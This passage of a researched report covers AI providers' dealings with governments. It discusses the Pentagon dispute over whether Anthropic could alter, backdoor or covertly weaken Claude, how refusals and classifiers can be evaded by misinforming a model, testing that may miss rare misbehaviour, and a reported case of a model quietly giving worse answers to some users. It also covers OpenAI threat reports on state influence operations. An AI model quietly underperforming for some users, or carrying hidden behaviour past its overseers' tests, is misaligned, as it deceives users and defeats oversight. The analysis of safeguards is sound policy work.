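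In a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with the company, Amodei called approaches of this kind "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The Decoder quoted the memo after it leaked. His technical argument was that a model lacks the facts on which the limits depend, such as whether a human will review its output, whether the people in a dataset are Americans, or whether a company's customers consented to the use of their data. He also wrote that refusals are unreliable and that getting round them can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

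Location data bought from a broker is an example of what he meant. A classifier that checks the analyst's request would receive a table of phone numbers, coordinates and times, and an instruction to rank the phones by how often they came near the base. The table need not show who owns the phones or how the broker got the records. If the analyst adds that the phones all belong to foreign nationals, neither the classifier nor the model can easily check this.

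Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a similar product, a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses, and Amodei had turned it down. He thought Palantir assumed that Anthropic merely had unhappy employees and needed something to placate them or hide what was happening from them. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told reporters that the company was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon projects.

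OpenAI responded to such doubts by saying that it did not rely on any single control. It cited the safeguards, the cloud-only deployment, its cleared staff, the contract and existing law, and said it was confident that the department could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. This response has some merit. One request for a profile reveals little, but a cleared engineer could ask about 40,000 similar requests from the same unit in a week, which would be hard to explain as a search for one spy. Amodei's argument is much stronger against the automatic blocking of single requests than against people reviewing use over time. But OpenAI did not say whether its staff can read the department's prompts, or what they would do if the department's answer did not satisfy them. Secrecy rules would presumably keep the staff from telling the public.

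Both companies had an interest in the argument. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just reached the deal Anthropic could not, and he later apologised for the memo's tone (Fortune, 2026). His criticism of refusals and classifiers also applies to Claude Gov, which has fewer technical controls than OpenAI described. Anthropic had held out for stricter contract wording, but it could not check whether the department followed that either.

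New evidence weakened OpenAI's claim within days. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The two sides had set aside a three-month implementation period to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms and particular deployment scenarios. OpenAI had therefore expressed confidence in the controls on 28 February before it had finished agreeing them with the customer. The evidence that would settle the matter, such as how often the classifiers have stopped a prohibited use, would be on classified systems.

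### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Department of War, by contrast, complained that Anthropic had too much control. On 2 March Michael wrote a memorandum to support the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also described "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and said the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

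The claims about remote control did not hold up in the lawsuits. In April the appeals court asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, a question that the law firm Jones Walker expected to be important. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company replied that after deployment it had no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch". In the California case, Anthropic submitted sworn statements that a deployed Claude model does not change or drift on its own, and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The government offered no contrary evidence.

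Michael's account also changed. On 17 March he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he submitted a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as a concession that the original fear was unfounded, and Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called the shift evidence of pretext.

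### Could it alter the next version?

The fear about updates is harder to dismiss. Harlow told the court that the department can take a rifle apart to check that it meets specifications, but cannot do this with a model because it is enormous and opaque. Anthropic could adopt a new policy position and train it into the next version without telling anyone. The department wants the latest models, so it would face this risk with every update.

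Several checks apply to the Claude models the department uses. Each new version is a complete replacement, and the department decides when to install it. Before that, the cloud companies and the department each test it by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. The department had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already used, looking for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim to have found any.

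The court concluded that the government had produced nothing to show that this testing would miss a vulnerability, but it did not find that the testing would catch one. Testers can only observe behaviour that their prompts bring out, so a model that refused or gave worse answers only in some rare situation might pass. Hegseth's order to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release also leaves less time for testing. If the department distrusts an update, it can keep the version it has, but it then goes without the new model's improvements.

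In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that lowered the quality of some answers to people who wanted help developing advanced language models, without telling them at the time. According to Understanding AI, the backlash was so strong that Anthropic soon began openly switching those users to a less capable model instead. This supports Harlow's point that a developer may quietly restrict uses it dislikes. But Anthropic had described the restriction in the system card, the document it publishes about a new model, and Fable was a commercial product with working filters. The monitor on Claude Gov cannot change an answer, so Anthropic would have had to train a similar limit into the model and get it past the department's tests.

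The risk is also not particular to Anthropic. Mongan noted at the hearing that every frontier developer has privileged access to an opaque model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Mongan added that a real saboteur would have agreed to any terms the department wanted and then committed the sabotage. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers around its models while the department is using them. The department accepted this, although it is closer to the power Michael first attributed to Anthropic than anything Anthropic had.

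The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor can endanger an operation without planning sabotage if it can withhold or change technology the military relies on, or attach conditions to its use. In September the appeals court upheld the department's other designation of Anthropic, under a broader statute. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a technology trade association, the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it.

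For Claude Gov, the institute's argument applies mostly to future models. Anthropic cannot withdraw a model the department has already installed, but it can decline to supply the next one. The department could then keep using the old version indefinitely, but without the kind of improvements its other suppliers were still delivering.

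## What published threat reports show about state users

A provider can see much more when people working for a government use ordinary accounts and hide who they are. Threat reports on some of these users are the main public evidence of how states misuse AI models. OpenAI began publishing such reports in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, some of which ran ordinary scams.

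The state-linked users in these reports (users whom a provider ties to a government or its contractors) come mostly from China, Russia and Iran. Those governments may misuse AI more than others do, but the pattern also depends on which users a provider can find and which cases it decides to publish.

### How a case reaches a report

An investigation can start inside the company or outside it. According to TechRepublic's *New OpenAI Report*, OpenAI's detection systems flagged unusual behaviour in three campaigns reported in June 2025. Meta provided the lead in another case, which OpenAI called "No Bell". The user was writing articles about African politics, including one that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

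State users are hard to find because much of what they ask for is ordinary. Translating a text, modifying code or creating a website could be innocent or part of an operation, and OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone". In October 2025, OpenAI banned users who appeared to work for Chinese government entities and wanted profiles of particular people. IT Brew (2025) reported that the models had given them only publicly available information. The answers alone would therefore not have looked alarming.

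OpenAI's investigators therefore also search social media for text that a suspicious account has generated with ChatGPT. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, used to lead threat intelligence at Meta, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). In the case of Rybar, the pro-Russian network, a user asked for seven tweets in one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another had 57.

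Attribution often relies on small clues. In early 2026 OpenAI described users who drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm, inviting US officials and policy analysts to do paid work. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a hacking case in which someone reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address they had used to register a ChatGPT account. Such clues are better at showing which country a user works from than which office employs them.

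OpenAI then bans the accounts and may share what it learned. It gave other platforms intelligence about the three campaigns from June 2025. In October 2026 it told "the relevant authorities" about two more, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The decision to publish a case is separate from enforcement, and OpenAI is fairly open about its priorities. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI says its mission requires it to disrupt attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to coerce critics, surveil communities or interfere covertly in democracies. A police force in a democracy could also use ChatGPT to surveil a community, but it would not count as an authoritarian regime or a proxy for one.

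Outsiders can check only some of the evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts, "very likely" from Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One supposed migration expert was an Australian professor of food chemistry.

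The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank. Fortune (2026) contacted one of its listed authors, who had not known the website was using her name. Anyone can also compare the copied articles with the originals. But only OpenAI has the account data it used to trace the operators to Russia. OpenAI could not say how the Russian operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

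### The cases OpenAI has reported

The table lists the main state-linked cases in OpenAI's reports from February 2024 to October 2026. It counts operations, not accounts, and some rows combine several operations. A case qualifies if OpenAI tied the users to a government or its contractor, or if the users carried out covert political activity or apparent espionage that served a government's interests.

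This rule excludes ordinary crime, even when it comes from one of the same countries. For example, OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer but does not link the developer to the Russian state. The rule also excludes a campaign run from several countries to defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina.

| Reported | Origin, and how sure OpenAI was | Who was behind it | Conduct | Does OpenAI serve the country? |
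|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | China, Iran, North Korea and Russia (stated as fact) | Five state-affiliated hacking groups | Research, translation, coding and phishing text | No |
| May 2024 | China, Iran and Russia (stated as fact) | Covert campaigns such as the Chinese network Spamouflage | Political posts and articles | No |
| May 2024 | Israel (stated as fact) | STOIC, a private company | Articles, comments and fake personas | Yes |
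| October 2024 and October 2025 | Russia (stated as fact) | Apparently a marketing company ("Stop News") | Influence content about Africa and the UK | No |
| February 2025 | China (apparent) | Nobody named | A social media monitoring tool; anti-American articles in Spanish | No |
| June 2025 | China ("likely"), Russia and Iran ("potentially") | Several separate groups | Covert influence, social engineering and hacking | No |
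| June 2025 | The Philippines ("apparently") | No government body | Comment spamming that favoured an incumbent at home | Yes |
| October 2025 | China (apparent) | Users linked to government entities | Profiles of individuals; a plan to track the travel of "Uyghur-related" people | No |
| October 2025 | China ("consistent with" its intelligence needs) | Hacking groups that security companies already tracked | Phishing and scripting | No |
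| February 2026 | China (stated as fact) | A person associated with law enforcement | Planning and reports for covert operations | No |
| February 2026 | China ("likely") | A supposed consulting firm | Emails that resembled attempts to recruit US officials | No |
| February 2026 | Russia ("likely") | Rybar; an unnamed user ("No Bell") | Political posts and articles | No |
| June 2026 | China ("likely") | A private contractor for provincial governments | Posts about US data centres; harassment of dissidents | No |
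| June 2026 | China ("likely") | Institution not established | Political cartoons and comments | No |
| August 2026 | Russia ("very likely") | Nobody named | Promotion of the Burke Institute | No |
| October 2026 | Russia (apparent) | Possibly a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations | A front organisation in Latin America | No |
| October 2026 | Iran (apparent) | Nobody named | Articles by invented journalists | No |

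OpenAI is usually more confident about which country users are working for than about who employs them. In the June 2026 case where it did not identify an institution, users asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and crowd movements in Shanghai. China's public security system uses these terms, but OpenAI did not treat this as proof that the users worked for it.

Other providers have reported on much the same countries. Microsoft published its own account of the five hacking groups alongside OpenAI's in February 2024. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers had used its Gemini models, and wrote mostly about groups from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia. In November 2025 Anthropic attributed with high confidence an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude's coding tool to do most of the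 hacking.

### A user linked to Chinese law enforcement

The most detailed of these cases involved a single ChatGPT account. In mid-October 2025 its user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. The six-part plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents, and stirring up anger about US tariffs.

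ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status report mentioned hashtags, and OpenAI's investigators found one of them on X, on the art site Pixiv and on Blogspot. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on one YouTube channel had more than four.

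The user's other status reports described much larger "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They claimed that one province had 300 people working on these operations and other provinces had similar teams. According to the reports, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about their public statements, and on another occasion spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the activist Jie Lijian. In 2023, the US broadcaster Voice of America had described such a rumour about Jie.

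The account gave OpenAI useful evidence because it contained the user's own paperwork. But an official reporting to superiors has a reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI said it could neither prove nor disprove all of the claims. Some of them are unflattering, though. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments.

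The ban probably did little to disrupt the operations themselves. The reports referred to Chinese models that the teams ran locally, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and OpenAI found no sign that its own models had written the posts it traced. The ban stopped the user from editing with OpenAI's models, but it also ended OpenAI's view of the programme.

### A contractor for Chinese provinces

The operators in the first June 2026 case were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company. OpenAI thought the company worked for provincial governments, but named neither the company nor the provinces. The team asked ChatGPT for English-language comments and comic strips blaming data centres and AI for rising electricity prices. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results with links to real news stories.

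Many Americans sincerely make the same argument about electricity that the team made, and OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate. The team broke OpenAI's rules through deception, posing as Americans from various backgrounds and, in Chinese-language work, as immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States. In one report, the team explained how to build believable Facebook accounts and keep backups in case the platform removed them.

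The same team also asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, whom the law enforcement user had targeted too. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him, but it helped with tasks that look harmless on their own, such as extracting usernames and formatting data for spreadsheets.

Hardly anyone engaged with the posts. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. It published the case anyway because of the target, AI infrastructure, which it described as a foundation of American technological leadership. It also found that accounts connected with the other operation in the report were spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. OpenAI needs data centres and has a reputation to protect, so it had an interest in publicising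 both operations. That is no reason to doubt the findings, but it suggests that size is not the only factor in whether an operation is reported.

### Two false fronts

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced bans on a Russian operation it named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it named "Bogus Bylines". Both used apparently independent people or organisations to carry their messages.

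The Russian operators used an invented woman called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre recruited local people, who apparently did their research in good faith, and much of what it published was their original work, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

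The operators of a Russian influence operation used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how they impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events the operators could use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Some of their false claims led to fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation in Category 5, higher than any other it had disrupted.

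OpenAI did not attribute the operation to an organisation. It found signs of a connection to a Russian group known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Lautman adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over Prigozhin's network. If both reports are right, a state agency may have been behind the accounts, but OpenAI's account data does not establish either of them.

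The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names to real publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors, as a real freelance journalist might. OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the network posted more after the US-Iran war began.

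The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, so the invented journalists had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI exposed them. It took that long even though OpenAI had access to the operators' prompts and does not serve the country they were in. A contractor in an allied country who wrote similar pitches without a VPN might never have attracted attention.

### A company in an allied country

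One reported case came from a close US ally. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) announced that the company had terminated accounts belonging to several covert campaigns, including one run by STOIC, an Israeli company. STOIC had used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent people to post them. KQED reported that some of its activity was aimed at elections in India. Meta also banned STOIC and sent it a cease and desist letter.

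OpenAI named the company, STOIC, but no client. Within days, *The New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned a STOIC campaign aimed at American lawmakers, which the ministry denied. OpenAI could see STOIC's prompts, but a contractor has little reason to name its client in them.

The STOIC case shows that OpenAI will ban and name a company in a country it serves. However, none of the cases in the table names a US agency, or any government as an OpenAI customer. A public body that broke the rules under its own contract would be a different kind of case, and no published example shows how OpenAI would handle it.

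### Why the same countries keep appearing

Real differences in conduct explain part of the pattern. These governments do run covert operations abroad. The harassment described in the law enforcement case matches accusations that US prosecutors made against Chinese officers in 2023, and Meta linked Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement the same year. But evidence of China's operations does not rule out similar operations by other governments.

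A government with a good legal position at home also has less need to hide. American police who want to monitor a demonstration can buy software from a contractor and use it openly. They may treat the people they monitor much as a covert operator would, but without the fake accounts or VPNs that an investigator might notice.

**Regional bans** make some users easier to remove. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so it can close an account in Moscow without deciding whether a batch of tweets is propaganda. It would have to decide that for a user in Israel or the Philippines, where a paying customer might also appeal. Regional bans alone cannot explain the published cases, because posing as journalists and running harassment campaigns would have broken OpenAI's rules anywhere. The bans also don't keep such users out, since the operators in all four of the cases from June and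 October 2026 connected through VPNs.

Threat reports probably contain so little about US agencies mostly because AI companies can't see how those agencies use their models. Anthropic, for example, can't see what the Department of War does on Claude Gov, so it has no case to publish. The Chinese user was visible only because they took their reports to a consumer app run by an American company. Their colleagues who used local models stayed hidden, so even the published Chinese cases are probably a small part of what China's operators do with AI.

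**Selective publication** is the hardest explanation to test, because the public can't see the cases a provider withholds. OpenAI has said it is interested in authoritarian regimes, and it loses nothing by embarrassing a government that could never be a customer. If it accused an agency that buys its models, it could lose the contract. The STOIC case is evidence that OpenAI doesn't protect every user from an allied country, though STOIC was a private company with no obvious power over OpenAI.

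Differences in detection and publication could greatly affect how many cases from each country appear in threat reports. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 groups in each of two countries break a provider's rules. The provider detects 50 groups in Country A but only five in Country B, where most of them use systems it cannot monitor. If it publishes 80% of the cases it finds in Country A and 20% of those in Country B, its reports will include 40 cases from Country A and one from Country B.

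| Invented numbers | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that break the rules | 100 | 100 |
| Share that the provider detects | 50% | 5% |
| Groups detected | 50 | 5 |
| Share of detected cases that it publishes | 80% | 20% |
| Cases published | 40 | 1 |

Countries A and B have the same number of violators, but the provider is ten times as likely to detect a group in Country A and four times as likely to publish what it finds there. These effects multiply, so the threat reports contain 40 cases from Country A and one from Country B. Someone who read only the reports might conclude that Country A was 40 times worse. Even with twice as many violators as Country A, Country B would appear in only two reports.

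If the provider published 80% of its cases from both countries but kept its different detection rates, Country B would appear in four reports. If it detected half of the groups in both countries but kept its different publication rates, Country B would appear in ten. With these numbers, better detection would do more to make the reports representative than a promise to publish everything. The real rates and the number of groups are unknown.

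### What data would separate the explanations

A provider could test for selective publication by releasing the number of state-linked investigations it completed in each country and the number it published. It must already have these figures. In the invented example, they would be 50 and 40 for Country A, and 5 and 1 for Country B. Readers would see that the provider published 80% of its cases from Country A and 20% from Country B, without learning any user's name.

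Isolating the effect of regional bans would require knowing the reason for each ban. Suppose that 500 groups in Country A use the model and only 100 of them do anything harmful. If the provider does not serve Country A, all 500 are breaking its rules, and if it detects half of them, it will record 250 bans there. In Country B, where it bans only for harmful conduct, it will record five. Country totals would make the gap look even larger than the threat reports do, unless the provider counted bans for location separately from bans for conduct.

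Detection is harder. A provider could at least state what share of its government traffic it can review and how often reviewers find a violation in that share. It could then compare that rate with the rate for ordinary business accounts. The comparison would be only a rough guide, because officials may behave differently on a network they know the provider cannot monitor.

Providers' transparency pages give less detail. Anthropic has released totals for the accounts it bans and the appeals it grants. These totals combine spammers and fraudsters with the occasional state-linked user, and without a breakdown by country and reason, they are not evidence for any one explanation over the others.

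OpenAI and Anthropic also publish counts of government requests for user data, such as those made in criminal investigations. These requests concern other people's accounts, so the counts would not include an agency that used its own account to profile protesters. For classified systems, any count of violations would have to come from the government.

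## Ruling parties and sitting leaders as users

Most of the covert political campaigns in OpenAI's threat reports targeted people in other countries. But OpenAI has also banned accounts that promoted a president or a ruling party to voters at home. The people behind such accounts may be officials, hired marketers or supporters, and the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic apply equally to all of them.

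### The rules on political use

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for research, internal memos and drafts of speeches that a person will deliver. It forbids campaigns from using it to produce bulk messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, to work out which voter should receive which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. OpenAI says it limits these uses to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

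Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described a ban on all political campaigning and lobbying. The company's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced it with narrower bans on deceptive and disruptive uses. Under the current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, users may not hide who sponsored a political message, invent supporters, or create content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official.

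| What a leader's office asks for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A draft of a speech the leader will give | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10,000 emails urging people to re-elect the leader | Banned, even if a person checks each one | Banned if the emails conceal that they are automated |
| Comments from invented citizens praising the leader | Banned | Banned |
| A realistic fake video of a rival, with no label | Banned | Banned |

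OpenAI's campaign restrictions, like Anthropic's policy, make no exception for people in office. OpenAI says they apply to all users, "not only official campaigns". Neither company has announced a government exception for political messaging.

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour the incumbent. Suppose that, a month before an election, a pensions ministry asks ChatGPT for 50,000 personal letters telling pensioners that the president has raised their payments. The letters name no party and ask for no votes, so the ministry could call them public information. An opposition party that asked for 50,000 letters attacking the president's record on pensions would clearly be campaigning. OpenAI's definition of campaigning includes implied advocacy, which might cover the ministry's letters too, but a reviewer would have to decide whether they were campaigning or government business.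 Anthropic's rules would probably allow the ministry's letters if they were accurate and disclosed that they were automated.

Models enforce some of these rules by refusing requests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports on simulated conversations in which a user tries to build an influence operation step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94% of the time. These refusals should apply to a president's press office as much as to a student. But a user who is refused can rephrase and try again, and a comment campaign doesn't need every attempt to succeed.

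### Three campaigns for incumbents

**Rwanda.** In June 2024, a month before Rwanda's presidential election, *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a network on X that supported President Paul Kagame and his party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. According to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024), at least 464 accounts had shared 650,000 posts since January. About half of the content dealt with the war in neighbouring Congo, and 16% targeted Kagame's critics. The network was detectable partly because some accounts had pasted in text that ChatGPT put before its answers.

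OpenAI followed up on this research and banned a set of accounts. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes batches of short comments in English, French and Kinyarwanda about the benefits the party had brought to the country. Some accounts on X posted hundreds of them an hour. OpenAI found no post with ten or more replies, likes or shares. The campaign's hashtags sometimes reached the top ten trends in Rwanda, but other accounts were using them too.

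Engagement may be a poor measure of what this network achieved. When the journalism group Forbidden Stories published an investigation of Kagame's government in May 2024, the 464 accounts produced 44% of the tweets that used its hashtag over the following days. Wack told Hervada (2025), in *Rwanda Classified*, that the apparent aim was to discredit the investigation and make the relevant information harder to find, which posts can do even if nobody likes them.

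OpenAI linked the accounts only to "individuals in Rwanda". VOA went further and attributed the campaign to Kagame's government. Party volunteers, a firm or a government office could have written the same comments.

The campaign continued after the bans. OpenAI had to ban new accounts that were generating similar content, and in February 2025 one account from the network posted 40 tweets about Congo in 11 minutes. Another posted images of South Africa's president sitting on a pile of minerals. Hervada traced these images to Grok, the AI model built into X. X had therefore both supplied the images and hosted the account, which was still active nearly eight months after the researchers identified it. There is no public record of any action over the images.

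**Ghana.** The candidate in this case was Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia, whom the ruling party had chosen to succeed a departing president. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) linked the accounts to DigitSol, a firm with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. Their operators used ChatGPT to write articles for a supposed youth initiative called "Empowering Ghana", whose website gave a street address in Australia.

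The operators also faked the initiative's audience. They would generate 30 comments praising one of Bawumia's policies and post them all from a single account, so a post with 30 to 32 comments probably had no more than two from real people. The initiative's Instagram page had about 900,000 followers, compared with 1,535 on X. Of the Instagram followers, 54% also followed one particular account about Australian legislation, so many were probably fake.

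OpenAI banned the accounts before the election on 7 December 2024, which Bawumia lost. The website and its social media pages kept publishing until the following day. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, also lists a network of 171 bot accounts that had promoted Bawumia since February. OpenAI's case study does not mention that network.

**The Philippines.** OpenAI's June 2025 report named Comm&Sense, a marketing company in Manila's business district of Makati. The company used ChatGPT to analyse posts about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., suggest themes for replies and write large numbers of comments, usually of up to ten words. Most praised Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, and some called her "Princess Fiona". Comm&Sense also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the operation, in which it said it had set up five TikTok channels to promote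 the president's agenda. According to Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive* (2025), the channels began posting as the midterm election campaign opened. Comm&Sense had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

Each channel had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers, and views of their videos ranged from under 100 to over a million. The comments on Facebook had little effect. The operators wanted to flood the replies to news stories, but the several hundred comments they generated for one story were a small fraction of the roughly 23,000 it received. OpenAI believes the operators tried several times to return after the ban.

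OpenAI rated the Ghanaian and Philippine campaigns Category 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, meaning it saw little or no sign that real people had spread the material.

### Why the reports stop at a firm

OpenAI could ban the accounts without knowing who had paid for these campaigns, because posing as ordinary citizens breaks its rules whoever the client is. Prompts and posts can connect an account to a company, but connecting the company to a president would normally require evidence of a payment or contract. In the Philippine case, OpenAI wrote only of a "presumed current client". The same accounts also produced ordinary commercial marketing, as a PR firm with several customers would.

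Even a payment record might not show who was responsible, because either a party or a businessman who wanted a favour from the winner could have hired the firm. In Rwanda, OpenAI did not even name a firm. These limits protect incumbents from false accusations, but they also make hiring a contractor a fairly safe way to break the rules. The contractor loses some accounts and a little of its reputation, and the politician it helped can deny knowing about the work.

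### AI images that leaders post openly

Leaders also post AI-generated media under their own names. PolitiFact found 36 posts using AI on Donald Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration in January 2025 and that October. Of these, 21 promoted or sensationalised Trump and his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three supported a policy message. The White House's account on X had posted at least 14.

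The pace increased sharply in 2026. The Irish Times' *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026) counted at least 75 apparently AI-generated posts by Trump up to late May, though its method probably missed some. Ten came in the first three months of the year, eight in April and 57 in the first three weeks of May. The 75 posts were under 3% of his more than 2,700 posts.

Few of these images would clearly break a provider's rules. PBS's *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him and we keep clicking* describes pictures of Trump as pope and as a king, and says they are too obviously fictitious to deceive anyone. Citizen Digital's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* mentions one of him on horseback beside George Washington. Anthropic's ban on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. A single flattering picture is not campaign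 messaging at scale under OpenAI's definition, although a steady supply before an election might be.

The person who posts an image is often not the person who made it. Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) found that just under a quarter of Trump's posts were reshares from social media, including videos by amateurs. Trump has sometimes said that he did not create the AI images on his feed. In February 2025 he posted a video of Gaza as a luxury resort with a golden statue of himself. Solo Avital, one of the film-makers behind it, later said they had made it as satire while trying out a tool from Arcana. Avital was therefore Arcana's user, and the company cannot enforce a usage policy against someone who only reposts the result.

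Elsewhere, it can be even harder to tell who made propaganda for a leader. ISS Africa's *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* describes hundreds of fake clips in which pop stars and Trump appear to endorse Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Admirers could have made them without help from his government. No provider is publicly known to have acted against their makers.

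### The altered arrest photograph

One White House post came much closer to a breach. On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest against immigration enforcement at a church in Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the arrest showing Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. The White House then posted what looked like the same photograph with tears running down her face. The caption called her "a far-left agitator", according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

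The altered image was realistic and carried no label. In NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, an official answered criticism with "The memes will continue." That defence suits a picture of the president as pope, which viewers can recognise as a joke, but someone who saw only the White House's version of the arrest could not tell that Levy Armstrong had not cried. Fortune (2026) also distinguished the picture from the administration's usual cartoonlike images.

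The tool was probably Google's, but the evidence is mixed. The Intercept (2026) checked the picture with SynthID, which looks for hidden markers that Google's AI tools put into images. The first result indicated that one of those tools had altered the picture. Google asked for further tests, which gave inconsistent results.

If someone did use a Google tool, they may well have broken Google's rules. Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids misleading people with intent to deceive about governmental processes, which arguably include an arrest by federal agents. The White House could reply that it meant to mock Levy Armstrong, not to deceive anyone. Anthropic's policy would be harder to get around because it forbids deceptive information about a person and separately forbids using its products to humiliate individuals.

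There is no public record of Google warning or suspending anyone over the picture. A watermark of this kind can show which company's tool made an image, but the public cannot learn from it whose account was used. Google might be able to find the account in its own records. It would then have to decide whether to penalise a White House employee, or perhaps a supporter who had sent the picture in.

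OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it is adding SynthID markers to its images and previewing a public tool for checking whether an image came from OpenAI. It also now responds to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, whoever makes the request. That rule would probably not cover a fake picture of someone crying during an arrest.

### How social media companies treated leaders

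Social media companies have faced a simpler version of this problem for years. They know which account belongs to a president, and its posts are public. Even so, they have often applied their rules to leaders late or leniently.

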